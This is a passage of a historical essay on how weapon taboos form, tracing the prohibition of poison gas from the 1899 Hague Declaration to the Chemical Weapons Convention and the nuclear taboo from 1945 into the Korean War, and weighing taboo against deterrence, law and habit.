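# How taboos on weapons and technologies arise, and whether they can be built on purpose

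## What a taboo on a weapon is, and how to tell it from fear, law or habit

A weapon taboo is a widely shared belief that nobody should use a particular kind of weapon, held so firmly that people mostly do not weigh the advantages and drawbacks each time they could use it. Poison gas and nuclear weapons are the standard examples. Campaigners have tried to make landmines and blinding lasers taboo too, and many people regard human cloning in a similar way. Some people are now trying to build comparable prohibitions on autonomous weapons, the use of AI to design biological weapons, and AI systems that improve themselves without human control. International relations scholars disagree about how much such beliefs restrain anyone and whether people can create them on purpose.

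No state has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, although American officials in the 1950s expected the atomic bomb to become ordinary, as most new weapons do. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted in 1956 that the world would accept nuclear use as soon as people could get the weapons. Lieutenant General James Gavin wrote two years later that they would become conventional because they were cheap, effective and easy to handle. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald (2005) quotes both predictions, which proved wrong, in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*. The novelist C. P. Snow was also wrong in 1960 when he called thermonuclear war within the decade a "mathematical certainty" unless the nuclear powers drastically cut their arsenals. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, the economist Thomas Schelling (2005) recalled that nobody seemed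 to find Snow's statement extravagant. Gas had earlier fallen out of battlefield use, since armies used it heavily in the First World War but largely avoided it on the battlefields of the Second.

### Norm, taboo, stigma and tradition

A norm is a shared standard of what a given kind of actor ought or ought not to do. A taboo is an especially forceful norm against something that people see as dangerous. Tannenwald adds that the taboo is the belief about the behavior, not the behavior itself. Decades without use therefore do not establish a taboo, since a weapon may have gone unused because nobody needed it. A taboo may also survive a violation if the violation horrifies people.

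A tradition of non-use is only the record of not using a weapon, whatever the reasons. Some writers mean more by the phrase. In *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Paul (2009) holds that the tradition carries an obligation of its own, partly because using the weapons would damage the user's reputation.

Stigma is the disgrace attached to a weapon and its users, and it does not depend on how many people the weapon kills. By Tannenwald's figures, the firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945 killed 80,000 to 100,000 people, and the Hiroshima bomb immediately killed 70,000 to 80,000. Americans at the time attached no special stigma to the atomic bomb, and about 86 percent of those surveyed shortly after the war approved of its use. The atomic bomb acquired a special stigma only later, and incendiary bombs never did. A taboo on one weapon may even help shield others from criticism by drawing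 attention away from them.

In her account, four features mark the nuclear prohibition as a taboo. It forbids something, it refers to a danger, and people expect awful or unpredictable consequences if anyone breaks it. It also has a bright line, so everyone can tell whether someone has crossed it. She adds a subjective element, the belief that a taboo exists, which can affect what leaders do. Leaders were already using the word "taboo" in the early 1950s, when there was hardly any record of non-use.

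Scholars disagree about whether a taboo must be absolute. Goddard and Larkin (2025) describe both positions in *Nuclear Shibboleths*. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery accept that a taboo can be conditional, since people hold a taboo against killing but excuse it in self-defense. Harald Müller replies that a prohibition with exceptions is not a taboo. His definition would leave very few taboos in international politics. A rule that allowed a weapon only when a state faced destruction would still keep it out of nearly every war, so it seems more useful to treat taboos as a matter of degree.

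### Why the line falls where it does

Enemies can settle on a bright line without talking to each other. Schelling called this kind of solution a focal point, a choice that people can converge on without agreement because it stands out. In the best-known example, retold by the American Economic Association, he asked students where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York if they could not communicate beforehand, and many chose the clock at Grand Central Station at noon. Two armies that want to keep a war limited have a similar problem. Each side can expect the other to think of "no gas", but "gas only against soldiers" raises questions about which soldiers, where and how much, which enemies would struggle to settle in the middle of a war.

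The same reasoning applies to small nuclear weapons. By the end of the 1950s engineers could build them with less explosive power than the largest conventional bombs, and some planners thought the prohibition should not cover them. It still did, and Schelling describes two kinds of reason. One was that there was no natural place to set a size limit. The other was closer to instinct: "If you have to ask that question you wouldn't understand the answer."

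A focal point still differs from a taboo. Drivers keep to one side of the road because everyone else does, but they aren't horrified by countries that chose the other side. If restraint rests on a focal point alone, it should end when one army crosses the line, and the other should reply in kind without shame, whereas under a taboo some people on the injured side should still hesitate. Tannenwald also objects that focal points are not natural. Somebody had to draw the line between nuclear and conventional weapons, then defend it while engineers kept building devices that blurred it. Schelling partly concedes this, since he thinks nuclear weapons are unique in large part because people perceive them that way.

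### The rival explanations

Deterrence is restraint that comes from fear of retaliation, and it is the usual explanation for the non-use of nuclear weapons. An obvious test is to look at wars in which the other side could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, lists several in which a nuclear power held back: the United States in Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War, Britain in the Falklands, and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. Fear of direct retaliation does not easily explain these cases, but fear of wider or later consequences still could. A non-nuclear enemy may have a nuclear patron, and a government may worry that breaking the precedent will put its own people at risk in a later war. This "self-deterrence" is ordinary self-interest and requires no moral feeling.

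Leaders may also leave a weapon unused because it would not help. *When the world's at stake*, an article in War on the Rocks, argues this about Vietnam, where military analysts calculated that they would need around 3,000 nuclear weapons a year to achieve the goals of Rolling Thunder, the American bombing campaign against the North. Tannenwald counters that fairly small weapons could have destroyed ports, bridges, railways and airfields. Separating uselessness from taboo requires a case where a planner reports a good target and a leader still refuses to use the weapon. But planners' own views of the weapon can affect what they report. During the Korean War, officers tended to find suitable targets if they favored nuclear use and none if they opposed it, so a judgment that the weapon is not useful can itself come from aversion to it.

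In the nuclear case, law came after the restraint. In 1996 the World Court found nuclear use "generally" unlawful but would not rule on use by a state whose survival was at stake. The later Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons had the support of 122 states, none of them nuclear-armed. When a treaty does ban a weapon, we can tell a taboo from law by how a government acts in cases the treaty does not cover, such as a war against an enemy who never signed or the invention of a new compound that the text leaves out. A government that cares only about the law will use the weapon in those cases.

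Habit is harder to tell from a taboo because it can become one. States may refrain from using a weapon for any reason, even a shortage of bombs, and repeated non-use can become a convention and then an obligation. Tannenwald counts this among the ways the nuclear taboo grew. One sign of the change is that the burden of proof shifts to whoever proposes using the weapon, and a good military argument is no longer enough. In 1945, by contrast, the burden fell on the few American officials who had doubts about the bomb.

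No test for a taboo can rule out that a weapon went unused by luck. In May 1953 the US National Security Council approved a contingency plan to attack China with atomic weapons if the Korean armistice talks broke down, and a few weeks later the Chinese agreed to acceptable terms. A later book by Tannenwald, also called *The Nuclear Taboo*, raises the related difficulty that the major powers fought no conventional war against each other during the Cold War, so nobody knows whether they would have kept one non-nuclear. Years without strong pressure to use a weapon are therefore only weak evidence of a taboo, and refusals to use it under pressure count for more.

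Concern for civilians can also be mistaken for a taboo on the weapon. Goddard and Larkin cite an estimate that an American strike on China's missile silos with Minuteman III missiles would kill three to four million people, and that low-yield precision weapons might reduce the toll to as few as 700. A taboo on nuclear weapons would forbid both strikes equally. But if leaders hold back because so many civilians would die, the newer weapons weaken that restraint, and officials could even cite the duty to spare civilians as a reason to use them.

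### What leaders say in private

Some of the best evidence for a taboo comes from people who wanted to end it. At a meeting of the National Security Council (1953) on February 11, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles said the Soviets had succeeded in setting atomic weapons apart from all others, and he urged the government to break down this "false distinction". At a special meeting of the National Security Council (1953) on March 31, President Eisenhower and Dulles agreed that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would have to be destroyed, and Dulles admitted that world opinion ruled out using one for the present. Both men were speaking in private and had no motive to invent a constraint they disliked.

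The March document is less clear evidence than it looks, though. S. Everett Gleason, a council official, wrote it up a week later, so the wording may be Gleason's. Eisenhower also said that a nuclear strike would damage relations with the allies because they expected to be the battleground in an atomic war. Deterrence would predict the same concern, since it comes from the allies' fear of Soviet bombs.

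Tannenwald calls such remarks "taboo talk" and distinguishes two kinds. Officials may treat other people's revulsion as one more drawback, as Dulles did. Or they may say that the act is simply wrong, or that a country like theirs does not do such things. The second kind is much stronger evidence that the speaker holds the taboo, but it is often hard to identify. Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs during the 1991 Gulf War, ruled out nuclear weapons by saying "we're not going to let that genie loose." William Burr observes in *Keeping a Tight Lid on Pandora's Box*, his review of Tannenwald's book for the Arms Control Association, that Powell may only have feared setting a bad precedent that would encourage more countries to build the bomb. Leaders who defer to other people's revulsion may also misjudge it. The survey experiment in Press, Sagan and Valentino's *Atomic Aversion* (2013)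 found only a weak aversion to nuclear use among the American public.

An invented case shows how the explanations differ. A government at war has a stock of poison gas that a treaty forbids it to use. Its army is stuck outside a fortified town, the general staff asks for permission to use the gas, and the cabinet refuses. Thirty years later, historians read the minutes of the cabinet meeting.

| Reason for the refusal | What the minutes should contain | What should reverse it |
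|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Estimates of the enemy's own gas and of the damage from a reply | The enemy loses the means to reply |
| Lack of usefulness | Wind, range and expected casualties, compared with ordinary shells | The staff finds a target where gas works better |
| Law | A legal adviser's reading of the treaty | The adviser finds an exception |
| Taboo | Anger or embarrassment at the request, talk of disgrace, little calculation | None of these changes by itself |

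Real cabinet minutes will mix taboo, fear, law and habit, and ministers may find it easier to talk about practical drawbacks than about scruples. A taboo is easiest to identify in entries where the cabinet refuses to use gas even though the enemy cannot retaliate, the military staff expects the gas to work, and the lawyer sees no obstacle.

There may also be no record of a debate. Internalization is the stage at which people take a norm for granted and no longer debate it, so nobody raises the option. Schelling never heard any public discussion of whether the Soviet Union might use nuclear weapons to avoid defeat in Afghanistan. But nobody discusses obsolete weapons either, so silence alone proves little. How people react when someone does propose the option is better evidence. In the 1970s, Schelling saw American arms controllers and energy analysts consider a proposal to generate clean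 electricity by setting off tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns. They rejected it unanimously and without argument, as if the objections were too obvious to state. If they had thought the idea merely impractical, they would have done some calculations.

### Use, possession and development

A taboo may forbid using a weapon, owning it or developing it, or only some of these. The nuclear taboo covers first use. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows five states to keep nuclear weapons pending disarmament and forbids nearly all others to acquire them. Tannenwald remarks that this is odd for a taboo, since the nuclear states may own the forbidden object and openly prepare to use it. The taboo on use was well established by the height of the arms race in the 1980s, when the world's arsenals held nearly 70,000 nuclear weapons.

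Outsiders can see some violations far more easily than others. A nuclear explosion in war is public at once, but a government can hide a stockpile, and early weapons development may look like ordinary research. A clear line is therefore easiest to draw at use. For a technology with no use in war, such as human cloning, a prohibition has to cover the research or the act itself. Prohibitions can also spread from one target to another. Engineers once proposed using nuclear explosions to dig canals and harbors. According to Schelling, the argument that defeated these proposals was that peaceful blasts would accustom the world to nuclear explosions and weaken the inhibition on the weapons.

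### Where a taboo might come from

Norm entrepreneurs, treaties and repeated declarations are three possible causes of a taboo, and each needs testing in every case. A norm entrepreneur is a person, group or state that tries to persuade others to adopt a new norm. Tannenwald gives much of the credit for the nuclear taboo to a grassroots movement and to non-nuclear states, which pressed for it against American resistance. The Soviet Union also pressed for it for its own reasons, so a norm entrepreneur need not be sincere. If campaigners created a taboo, their campaign should come before officials change how they reason, and officials should mention the pressure.

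A treaty may create a belief about a weapon or only record one that states already hold. It can also work indirectly, because each new agreement adds a forum in which a government would have to defend a decision to use the weapon. This makes the decision harder even where the treaty leaves use legal.

Declarations are the easiest of the three to make and the hardest to assess. In 1953 Eisenhower approved a policy paper stating that the United States would consider nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions", and American officials told NATO the following spring that the weapons must now count as conventional. As Schelling put it, "Saying so cannot make it so." In September 1964 President Johnson declared the opposite, that there was no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon, and that view prevailed. But Johnson could point to nineteen years in which no nation had used a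 nuclear weapon, so comparing the two declarations cannot show how much his words mattered beyond that record.

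## Poison gas, 1899 to 1997

Governments outlawed gas shells before anyone had any. With nuclear weapons, restraint came first and law followed. The political scientist Richard Price based the best-known explanation of the gas taboo on this unusual early ban, first in *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo* (1995) and then in a book, *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997). Price thinks the taboo owes more to accident, and to the way later legal texts built on earlier ones, than to anything peculiarly horrible about gas.

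### Poison before gas

Zanders (2025) shows in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* that early attitudes to poison in war were mixed, though people often trace the taboo to an ancient loathing of it. The Laws of Manu, an Indian treatise of about the second or third century, forbids a king to fight with poisoned weapons, but the Arthashastra, a manual of statecraft from the same period, gives many instructions for using them. In 1271–72 the Shiite jurist al-Muhaqiq al-Hilli prohibited spreading poison over an enemy, but allowed it if there was no other way to win.

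European jurists began to argue for a firm rule against poison in the sixteenth century. In 1675 France and the Holy Roman Empire agreed not to use poisoned bullets against each other, the first international accord of its kind. The Union army's code of 1863 excluded poison "in any manner" from modern warfare. But these rules protected only people whom the lawmakers regarded as equals. Well into the nineteenth century, settlers and the troops supporting them used strychnine to kill Indigenous people whose land they were taking.

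### A ban on a weapon nobody had

When twenty-six states met at The Hague in 1899, the rule against poison was so familiar that the delegates adopted it without discussion. They debated gas at length and covered it in a separate text, the *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*. Its parties agreed not to use projectiles whose sole object was to spread "asphyxiating or deleterious gases". The declaration applied only in wars between parties, and it stopped applying once a non-party joined the fighting.

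The delegates treated gas separately from poison. Zanders explains that by then "poison" suggested natural toxins and a primitive past, while "asphyxiating gas" suggested chemistry and progress. Alfred Mahan, the American naval delegate, objected that nobody had yet tried gas, and that it might prove decisive without causing needless suffering. The United States refused to sign, and Britain followed because the declaration no longer had everyone's support.

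The other delegates had little to lose. The conference had failed to limit armaments and needed some agreements to show for itself. Price calls the gas ban "almost a throwaway" in an interview for the BackStory radio segment *The Thin Red Line*.

In April 1915 German troops opened cylinders of chlorine near Ypres and let the wind carry it into the Allied trenches. Cylinders are not projectiles, so the attack fell outside the wording of the declaration. The Germans also argued that gas was no crueler than blowing soldiers apart with howitzers.

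The ban did slow the escalation a little. France at first refused to fire shells filled with phosgene, a deadlier gas, and relented only in February 1916, when Verdun seemed in danger. The head of the French chemical services later claimed to have withheld the shells until Germany violated the letter of the declaration by firing gas shells of similar toxicity, though Price warns that such postwar accounts should be treated with caution.

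By the end of the war, high commands were letting field commanders decide whether to fire gas shells. BackStory cites an estimate that 40 percent of artillery shells carried chemicals. In *The Moral Status of Chemical Weapons*, Mattox borrows Alexander Pope's lines about vice to say that the combatants "first endured, then pitied, then embraced" gas. Zanders writes that for front-line soldiers, gas had become one misery among many, along with rats, rain and shelling.

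Some of these soldiers felt a taboo against gas, but others came home defending it. If horror had been enough to produce the taboo, these soldiers should have felt it most strongly. In 1926 the American Legion, a veterans' organization, called gas one of the most humane weapons of the war (Price 2013, *The World's Red Line*). Official statistics supported the defenders. Britain counted 180,983 soldiers gassed, of whom 6,062, or 3.3 percent, died. Documents released later showed that the official figures had left out whole categories of casualties.

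### Washington and Geneva

Lord Robert Cecil, a British politician who helped found the League of Nations, was the most persistent official opponent of gas after the war. When Britain raised the subject at the League in 1920, the League's military advisers replied that gas was cruel but no more so than some other methods, provided armies used it only on combatants. They said using it against civilians would be "barbarous and inexcusable". But their president admitted that nobody could confine gas to a well-defined area, and Cecil used this admission to argue against them the following year. The League produced little beyond reports, because most governments thought its job was to abolish war and saw no point in improving the rules for fighting one.

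Supporters of gas weapons probably did more to frighten the public than Cecil did. American and British chemical companies wanted tariffs, and the chemical warfare services wanted to survive peacetime budget cuts, so both exaggerated what gas could do. In March 1921 the *New York Times* used reports from the US Chemical Warfare Service for a front-page story headlined in part "3 Drops of Poison Kill Any One They Touch". Opponents of gas were spreading the same fears, and nobody had a reason to correct the exaggerations. By 1926 members of the service were insisting that gas was not so terrible, and the president of the American Chemical Society blamed the public's feelings on hysteria and propaganda.

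At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts from the five main naval powers nearly made gas legal. It reported that no nation would dare rely on a ban that an unscrupulous enemy might break, that nobody could restrict chemicals with so many peacetime uses, and that the only practical limit was to forbid gas attacks on cities. This was an attempt at conventionalization, which means deliberately getting a stigmatized weapon treated as an ordinary one.

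The American delegation overruled its own experts. Charles Evans Hughes, the secretary of state, read out the opinion of an advisory committee that President Harding had chosen to represent the public. The committee wanted gas banned outright and classed with poisoning wells and spreading disease. That comparison is an early example of grafting, which means winning acceptance for a new prohibition by attaching it to one people already accept. Elihu Root, a former secretary of state, then drafted an article citing the Hague texts and the Versailles peace treaty, which had forbidden Germany to make or import gas. The other four delegations accepted it the next day.

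According to Price and Tannenwald in *Norms and Deterrence*, the other delegations gave way easily because they thought the article was neither new nor important. It seemed only to repeat earlier bans, and it left everyone free to go on preparing for gas warfare. Hughes would have settled for the experts' version if the other delegations had resisted. In public, though, Root predicted that world opinion would punish any violator with "national ruin". The treaty never came into force because France objected to its submarine provisions and would not ratify it.

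The wording survived because of another accident. In May 1925 the League opened a conference on the arms trade, and the American delegate proposed restricting exports of gas. The proposal ran into trouble because the same chemicals had ordinary industrial uses, and because an export ban would leave countries without a chemical industry defenseless against those that had one. The delegates decided that it made no sense to restrict the trade in gas while its use was still lawful. So they took the gas article from the Washington treaty, added bacteriological warfare at Poland's insistence, and made it a separate agreement, the Geneva Protocol, opened for signature on June 17. Zanders points out that if the United States had ratified an earlier arms trade treaty, signed in 1919, the conference would never have met.

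The protocol banned using gas but not making or storing it. It was a contract between its members, so a government could still use gas against a state that had not joined, or in reply to a member that had used it first. Many governments stated this in formal reservations, some of which also allowed gas against an enemy whose allies had used it. In practice they had promised only not to use gas first. The United States did not join until 1975. In the Senate debate of 1926, David Reed complained that the protocol would stop Americans from gassing "the next savage race with which we find ourselves in war" and force them to use bayonets and shrapnel instead.

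### Price's genealogy

Following the philosophers Friedrich Nietzsche and Michel Foucault, Price uses "genealogy" to mean a history of a moral rule that does not assume the rule arose for the reasons people now give for it. People usually explain the gas taboo by saying that gas is exceptionally cruel, that it is militarily useless, or that humans have an inborn aversion to poison. Price argues that none of these is a sufficient explanation. Soldiers disagreed about how cruel gas was, general staffs often judged it useful, and an inborn aversion would not explain why so many veterans got used to it.

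In Price's account, the most important early factor was that the Hague ban came before gas was used in war. New weapons such as the crossbow and the submarine often provoked outrage that faded as militaries adopted them. Because gas was already banned, the Allies could accuse Germany in 1915 of breaking its word as well as of cruelty. After that, any use of gas was controversial, even against soldiers, whereas other weapons caused a scandal only when used against civilians, the wounded or the shipwrecked.

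Early law also gave later politicians something to appeal to. The drafters at Versailles treated gas as already prohibited, Root cited Versailles and The Hague, and the delegates at Geneva copied Root. At each stage they could present themselves as reaffirming an old rule, which was much easier than agreeing on a new one. Price describes this as the ban coming to serve as its own justification. In the preamble of 1925 the signatories declared that "the general opinion of the civilised world" had justly condemned gas and that most of the world's powers had already prohibited it by treaty. This was partly a bluff, since the same delegates had concluded during the negotiations that no global ban existed.

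The final part of the argument is that gas stayed shocking because it was rare. New weapons normally become less shocking as the public gets used to them, as happened with bombing, but few civilians were exposed to gas in the First World War, and few have been since. Each year without gas made its next use more shocking, whatever the reason it had not been used before.

I find Price's account of the legal texts convincing, but the Hague ban on gas cannot have been enough on its own to create the taboo. The same conference also banned dropping explosives from balloons, years before there were bombers, and no taboo on bombing from the air followed. The delegates limited that ban to five years, so it had less time to gain authority. Price can also answer that the histories of the two weapons diverged by chance after 1899. But a theory that relies so heavily on chance explains the taboo in hindsight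 better than it predicts which early bans will last.

### "Civilized" enemies

The Hague Declaration covered only wars among its members, and joining such agreements was one of the marks of a "civilized" state. Price also argues that this made gas harder to use against other members and easier to use against outsiders.

Italy's invasion of Ethiopia in October 1935 is the main example. Both countries belonged to the Geneva Protocol. From that December, Italian aircraft attacked with tear gas and then with mustard gas, first in bombs and later from spray tanks. Mustard gas burns the skin and lungs, and many Ethiopian soldiers fought barefoot or in sandals. *The use of chemical weapons in the 1935–36 Italo-Ethiopian War* (Grip and Hart, 2009) cites a later American intelligence bulletin that put the number of mustard bombs at 4,336. A Soviet estimate attributed 15,000 of 50,000 Ethiopian casualties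 to chemical weapons, but Grip and Hart doubt that anyone will ever establish reliable figures.

Italy forced some captured foreign medical staff to sign statements that there had been no gas attacks. It also argued that the protocol allowed gas as a reprisal for Ethiopian war crimes, and its spokesmen said Ethiopia was "not worthy of the rank of a civilized nation". It never defended gas as a humane weapon. Emperor Haile Selassie appealed to the League in person in June 1936, but the League failed to intervene. Italy did not officially admit the gas attacks until 1996.

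Governments also ignored reports that Japan was using gas in China. But when there was only a suggestion in 1936 that one side in Spain might use gas, British diplomats warned that using it, even in reprisal, would have grave consequences. Price takes this difference as evidence of a double standard.

Part of this pattern has less interesting explanations. Britain and France wanted Italy's help against Germany, which gave them a reason to treat it leniently whatever they thought of Ethiopians, and Spain was much closer to them than China was. Deterrence theory also predicts that states will gas enemies who cannot retaliate in kind. Still, Price and Tannenwald list wars in which a state had gas but did not use it against an enemy that had none, including Korea, Algeria and the Soviet war in Afghanistan. In Vietnam the United States used tear gas and defoliants, which it refused to count as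 chemical weapons, but no lethal gas. Neither a rule that protected only "civilized" enemies nor fear of gas in return would explain this restraint.

### The Second World War

After Ethiopia, many people expected the next European war to be a gas war. All the main belligerents had gas, but none used it on the European battlefields. Historians usually give three reasons: each side threatened to retaliate, governments and the public disliked gas, and the armies were not ready to use it.

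Fear of retaliation was probably the main reason gas was not used on European battlefields in the Second World War. Price accepts that it largely explains Hitler's restraint, even at moments such as the Normandy landings, when gas might have been decisive. Hitler's government murdered people with gas in its concentration camps, so moral scruple is hardly a plausible explanation.

Price and Tannenwald reply that fear of retaliation needs explaining too, since both sides bombed cities with incendiaries and sank merchant ships with submarines, knowing that the enemy could do the same. Price and Tannenwald argue that both sides feared an exchange of gas more because decades of law and argument had made gas a threshold that everyone recognized. A simpler possibility is that troops can protect themselves against gas better than against most new weapons, so a gas war between two equipped armies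 might have caused a great deal of trouble for little gain.

The armies' unreadiness is better evidence for the taboo, because the ban helped cause it. Price told BackStory that when American officers asked for money for gas, President Roosevelt's attitude was that the country was not supposed to use such weapons. International law was also one reason gas had low priority in Germany, according to German accounts after the war. Each side came to believe the other was better prepared, which made retaliation look worse. The political scientist Jeffrey Legro attributes the unreadiness mainly to the armies' own cultures, in which officers neglected gas because they disliked it as foreign to their way of fighting. The two explanations are hard to separate, since officers' distaste may come partly from the stigma, and a legal ban gives them a convenient reason to neglect a weapon they already dislike.

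Restraint in the Pacific is harder to explain by deterrence. Price and Tannenwald argue that Japan posed no serious threat of retaliating with gas, and that gas would have worked well against troops in caves and tunnels. Brigadier General Alden Waitt called it "the most promising of all weapons for overcoming cave defenses". The United States still did not use it. Until Germany surrendered, American leaders might have worried that using gas in the Pacific would lead to its use in Europe, but this concern cannot explain their restraint in the last three months of the war.

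The restraint was weakening by then, however. Roosevelt, who detested gas, had died, and his successor, Harry Truman, did not seem to share that feeling. Racist propaganda against the Japanese had also made gas more acceptable to Americans. General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, proposed using it in 1945. In *Unthinkable and Tragic*, Dolan (2013) uses the proposal to argue that a taboo can stop restraining a leader when it conflicts with another norm the leader holds. Price wonders whether the United States would have used gas if the island campaign had lasted another year or two. The taboo seems to have been real in 1945, but too weak to rely on.

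### From Iraq to the Chemical Weapons Convention

Iraq used mustard gas and the nerve agents sarin and tabun in its war with Iran from 1980 to 1988, and in 1988 it killed thousands of civilians with gas in the Kurdish town of Halabja. For most of the war it denied using chemical weapons. When Iraqi leaders finally admitted it, they said they supported the general prohibition but had a right to defend their homeland. Price thinks this matters because Germany in 1915 and the American Legion in 1926 had openly defended gas as humane, and by the 1980s even a government using gas would not make that argument.

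Few governments did much to punish Iraq for its gas attacks. The Reagan administration played them down, and Price (2013) sees the weak response as part of the old habit of tolerating gas outside the industrialized world. Tariq Aziz, the Iraqi foreign minister, drew the same distinction in July 1988 when he told Western critics, "You are living on a civilized continent." The Reagan administration also had a strategic reason for leniency, since it did not want Iran to win the war.

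The diplomatic response came late. The United Nations set up a procedure for investigating alleged gas attacks in 1987, and governments met in Paris in January 1989 to try to restore the protocol's authority. They reached an understanding that the ban also applied inside a state's own borders. Outrage over Halabja helped push governments toward a much stronger treaty, according to The Conversation. That treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, opened for signature in January 1993 and came into force on April 29, 1997.

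The convention closed most of the gaps left in 1925. Its members may not develop, produce, store or use chemical weapons under any circumstances, so they gave up the right to retaliate in kind. They must also destroy any stocks they have. Many toxic chemicals have peaceful uses, a problem the arms trade conference had failed to solve, so the negotiators defined a chemical weapon largely by its purpose, an idea that had appeared in a British draft treaty of 1933. Inspectors from a new body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, check that members comply. Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017, and the United States destroyed the last of the world's declared stocks in July 2023.

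Some Arab governments resisted the convention, arguing that they should not have to give up gas while Israel kept its nuclear weapons. They demanded that all "weapons of mass destruction" be given up together, and did not claim that using gas was acceptable. The great powers, however, had an obvious interest in outlawing gas. Around 1900 people had feared it as a future weapon of strong states, but by the 1990s it looked like a cheap deterrent for weak ones.

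### Campaigners, treaties and declarations

Campaigners had less influence on the gas taboo than one might expect. The International Committee of the Red Cross appealed against gas in February 1918, but both sides questioned its motives. Cecil kept the subject under discussion at the League but could not secure a ban there. Public pressure succeeded most clearly in Washington, where an advisory committee speaking for the public prevailed over the experts. Even there, people trying to sell gas had created some of the public's fear of it.

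Treaties are the strongest candidate for a cause of the taboo. They discouraged armies from preparing for gas warfare and gave each new conference a text to copy. Their effect was slow and mostly indirect, and a treaty alone was not enough. Root's treaty of 1922 also forbade submarine attacks on merchant ships, in the same grand language about public opinion, but submarines sank merchant ships throughout the Second World War.

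Root was exaggerating when he wrote that the civilized world had condemned gas. Zanders thinks opposition to gas was less widespread in the early 1920s than later writers have assumed. Yet repeating Root's declaration seems to have helped make it true, while Eisenhower's claim that nuclear weapons were ordinary munitions failed. Root could cite older law, and his declaration did not require any government to change its plans at once.

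In an essay excerpted on the history site Bunk, Price attributes the taboo to moral argument, repeated agreements, lucky timing and, perhaps most important, the record of non-use. That record was due in large part to fear of retaliation, but people later took it as evidence that gas was immoral. At a US Senate hearing on Iraq in June 1990, someone remarked that gas must be reprehensible because even Hitler had not used it in the war, though nobody present knew why he hadn't.

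## Nuclear weapons, 1945 to 1991

Governments had banned gas shells before any army owned them, but no treaty mentioned the atomic bomb when the United States dropped two on Japan in August 1945. About 86 percent of Americans surveyed soon afterward approved. President Truman first justified the bombings as repayment for Pearl Harbor and Japanese atrocities. Two months later, in a message to Congress, he added that they had saved American lives. Henry Stimson, the wartime secretary of war, later wrote that the bomb had seemed "as legitimate as any other of the deadly explosive weapons".

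A few people were already comparing the bomb with gas. The Franck report, written in June 1945 by scientists on the bomb project, opposed dropping the bomb on Japan without warning and suggested that public opinion might rule it out as it had ruled out gas. After the war, reports of deaths from radiation made American officials worry that the bomb would be compared with gas. Tannenwald thinks this is why the War Department and General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, played down radiation sickness. In 1946 Stimson's former assistant Harvey Bundy wrote that planners had set the height of the explosion partly to avoid any charge of using poison gas. The historian Barton Bernstein doubts this, since officials had hardly thought about radiation before Hiroshima, but Bundy's remark shows that the comparison worried them by 1946.

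Nuclear weapons could have become accepted, as bombers did, or taboo, as gas did. Tannenwald traces four pathways by which they became taboo. The earliest was the decisions of individual leaders, and the others were states' attempts to discredit each other's weapons, repeated non-use, and pressure from society.

### Truman keeps the bomb from the generals

Leaders may hold back from using a weapon because they think it is wrong or because they stop believing it is useful. Truman seems to have had moral doubts. On August 10, 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, he saw reports and photographs of the damage and ordered a halt to the atomic bombing, telling the cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was "too horrible". In 1946 he put the bombs in the custody of a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, and kept the decision to use them for himself. He explained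 that the bomb killed women, children and unarmed people, so "we have got to treat this differently from rifles and cannon".

This arrangement made restraint easier. Unlike the field commanders who fired gas shells in 1918, a general who wanted to use an atomic bomb had to ask the president, who could prevent its use by refusing. Truman loosened the rule once, in April 1951, when the commander in Korea received advance authority to retaliate with atomic weapons against a major Chinese air attack from outside Korea.

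Truman did not treat the bomb as forbidden, though. According to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Posture During the Cold War* (2020), the stockpile reached 720 bombs in his last year in office, and he approved the hydrogen bomb. In September 1948 the National Security Council concluded that the armed forces must be ready to use atomic weapons promptly and that the president would decide whether to use them (quoted in The President and the Bomb's *1952 FRUS Staff Study*, 1952). Truman need not have had a moral reason for keeping that decision, since few presidents would want a general to be able to start an atomic war. But whatever his reasons, presidential control set the bomb apart from other weapons in law and in military routine.

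### "Weapons of mass destruction"

Tannenwald calls the second pathway normative power politics, in which a state tries to make a rival's best weapon look illegitimate. The United States relied on the bomb to offset the larger Soviet army, so the Soviet Union gained by discrediting it. Throughout the 1940s and 1950s, Soviet diplomats proposed banning the bomb's use. In 1950 the World Peace Council, a communist-led organization, launched the Stockholm petition for a ban, and 500 million people soon signed. China's leaders joined the campaign, hoping to discourage the United States from using the bomb in Korea.

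American officials dismissed all this as propaganda from a government that was building its own bombs. They were right about the motive, but they still felt obliged to attend disarmament talks to avoid looking like the obstacle to peace, and the talks gave critics of the bomb a permanent forum.

The phrase "weapons of mass destruction" came from a communiqué that the United States, Britain and Canada issued in November 1945. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, drafted the original wording. The communiqué called for eliminating atomic weapons and all other major weapons "adaptable to mass destruction", by which Bush mainly meant biological ones. The UN General Assembly repeated the words in its first resolution, in January 1946. In August 1948 the UN Commission for Conventional Armaments had to settle which weapons lay outside its remit. It defined the excluded weapons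 as atomic explosives, radioactive material, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon with comparable effects.

This was grafting, though perhaps nobody intended it. Governments had condemned gas for decades, and the definition put the bomb in the same class without anyone having to win an argument about the bomb's morality. The category also helped create the line that Schelling treats as a focal point. Fire had destroyed cities as thoroughly as atomic bombs had, so a planner in 1948 could reasonably have drawn the line around all city bombing, or drawn no line at all.

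### Korea and the habit of non-use

The Korean War was the first war in which the United States had the bomb and was in danger of losing. In late November 1950, as Chinese troops drove the American-led forces back, Truman gave reporters the impression that the United States was actively considering using atomic weapons. Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, rushed to Washington. Officials from poorer countries accused the United States of being ready to use a weapon on Asians that it would not use on Europeans.

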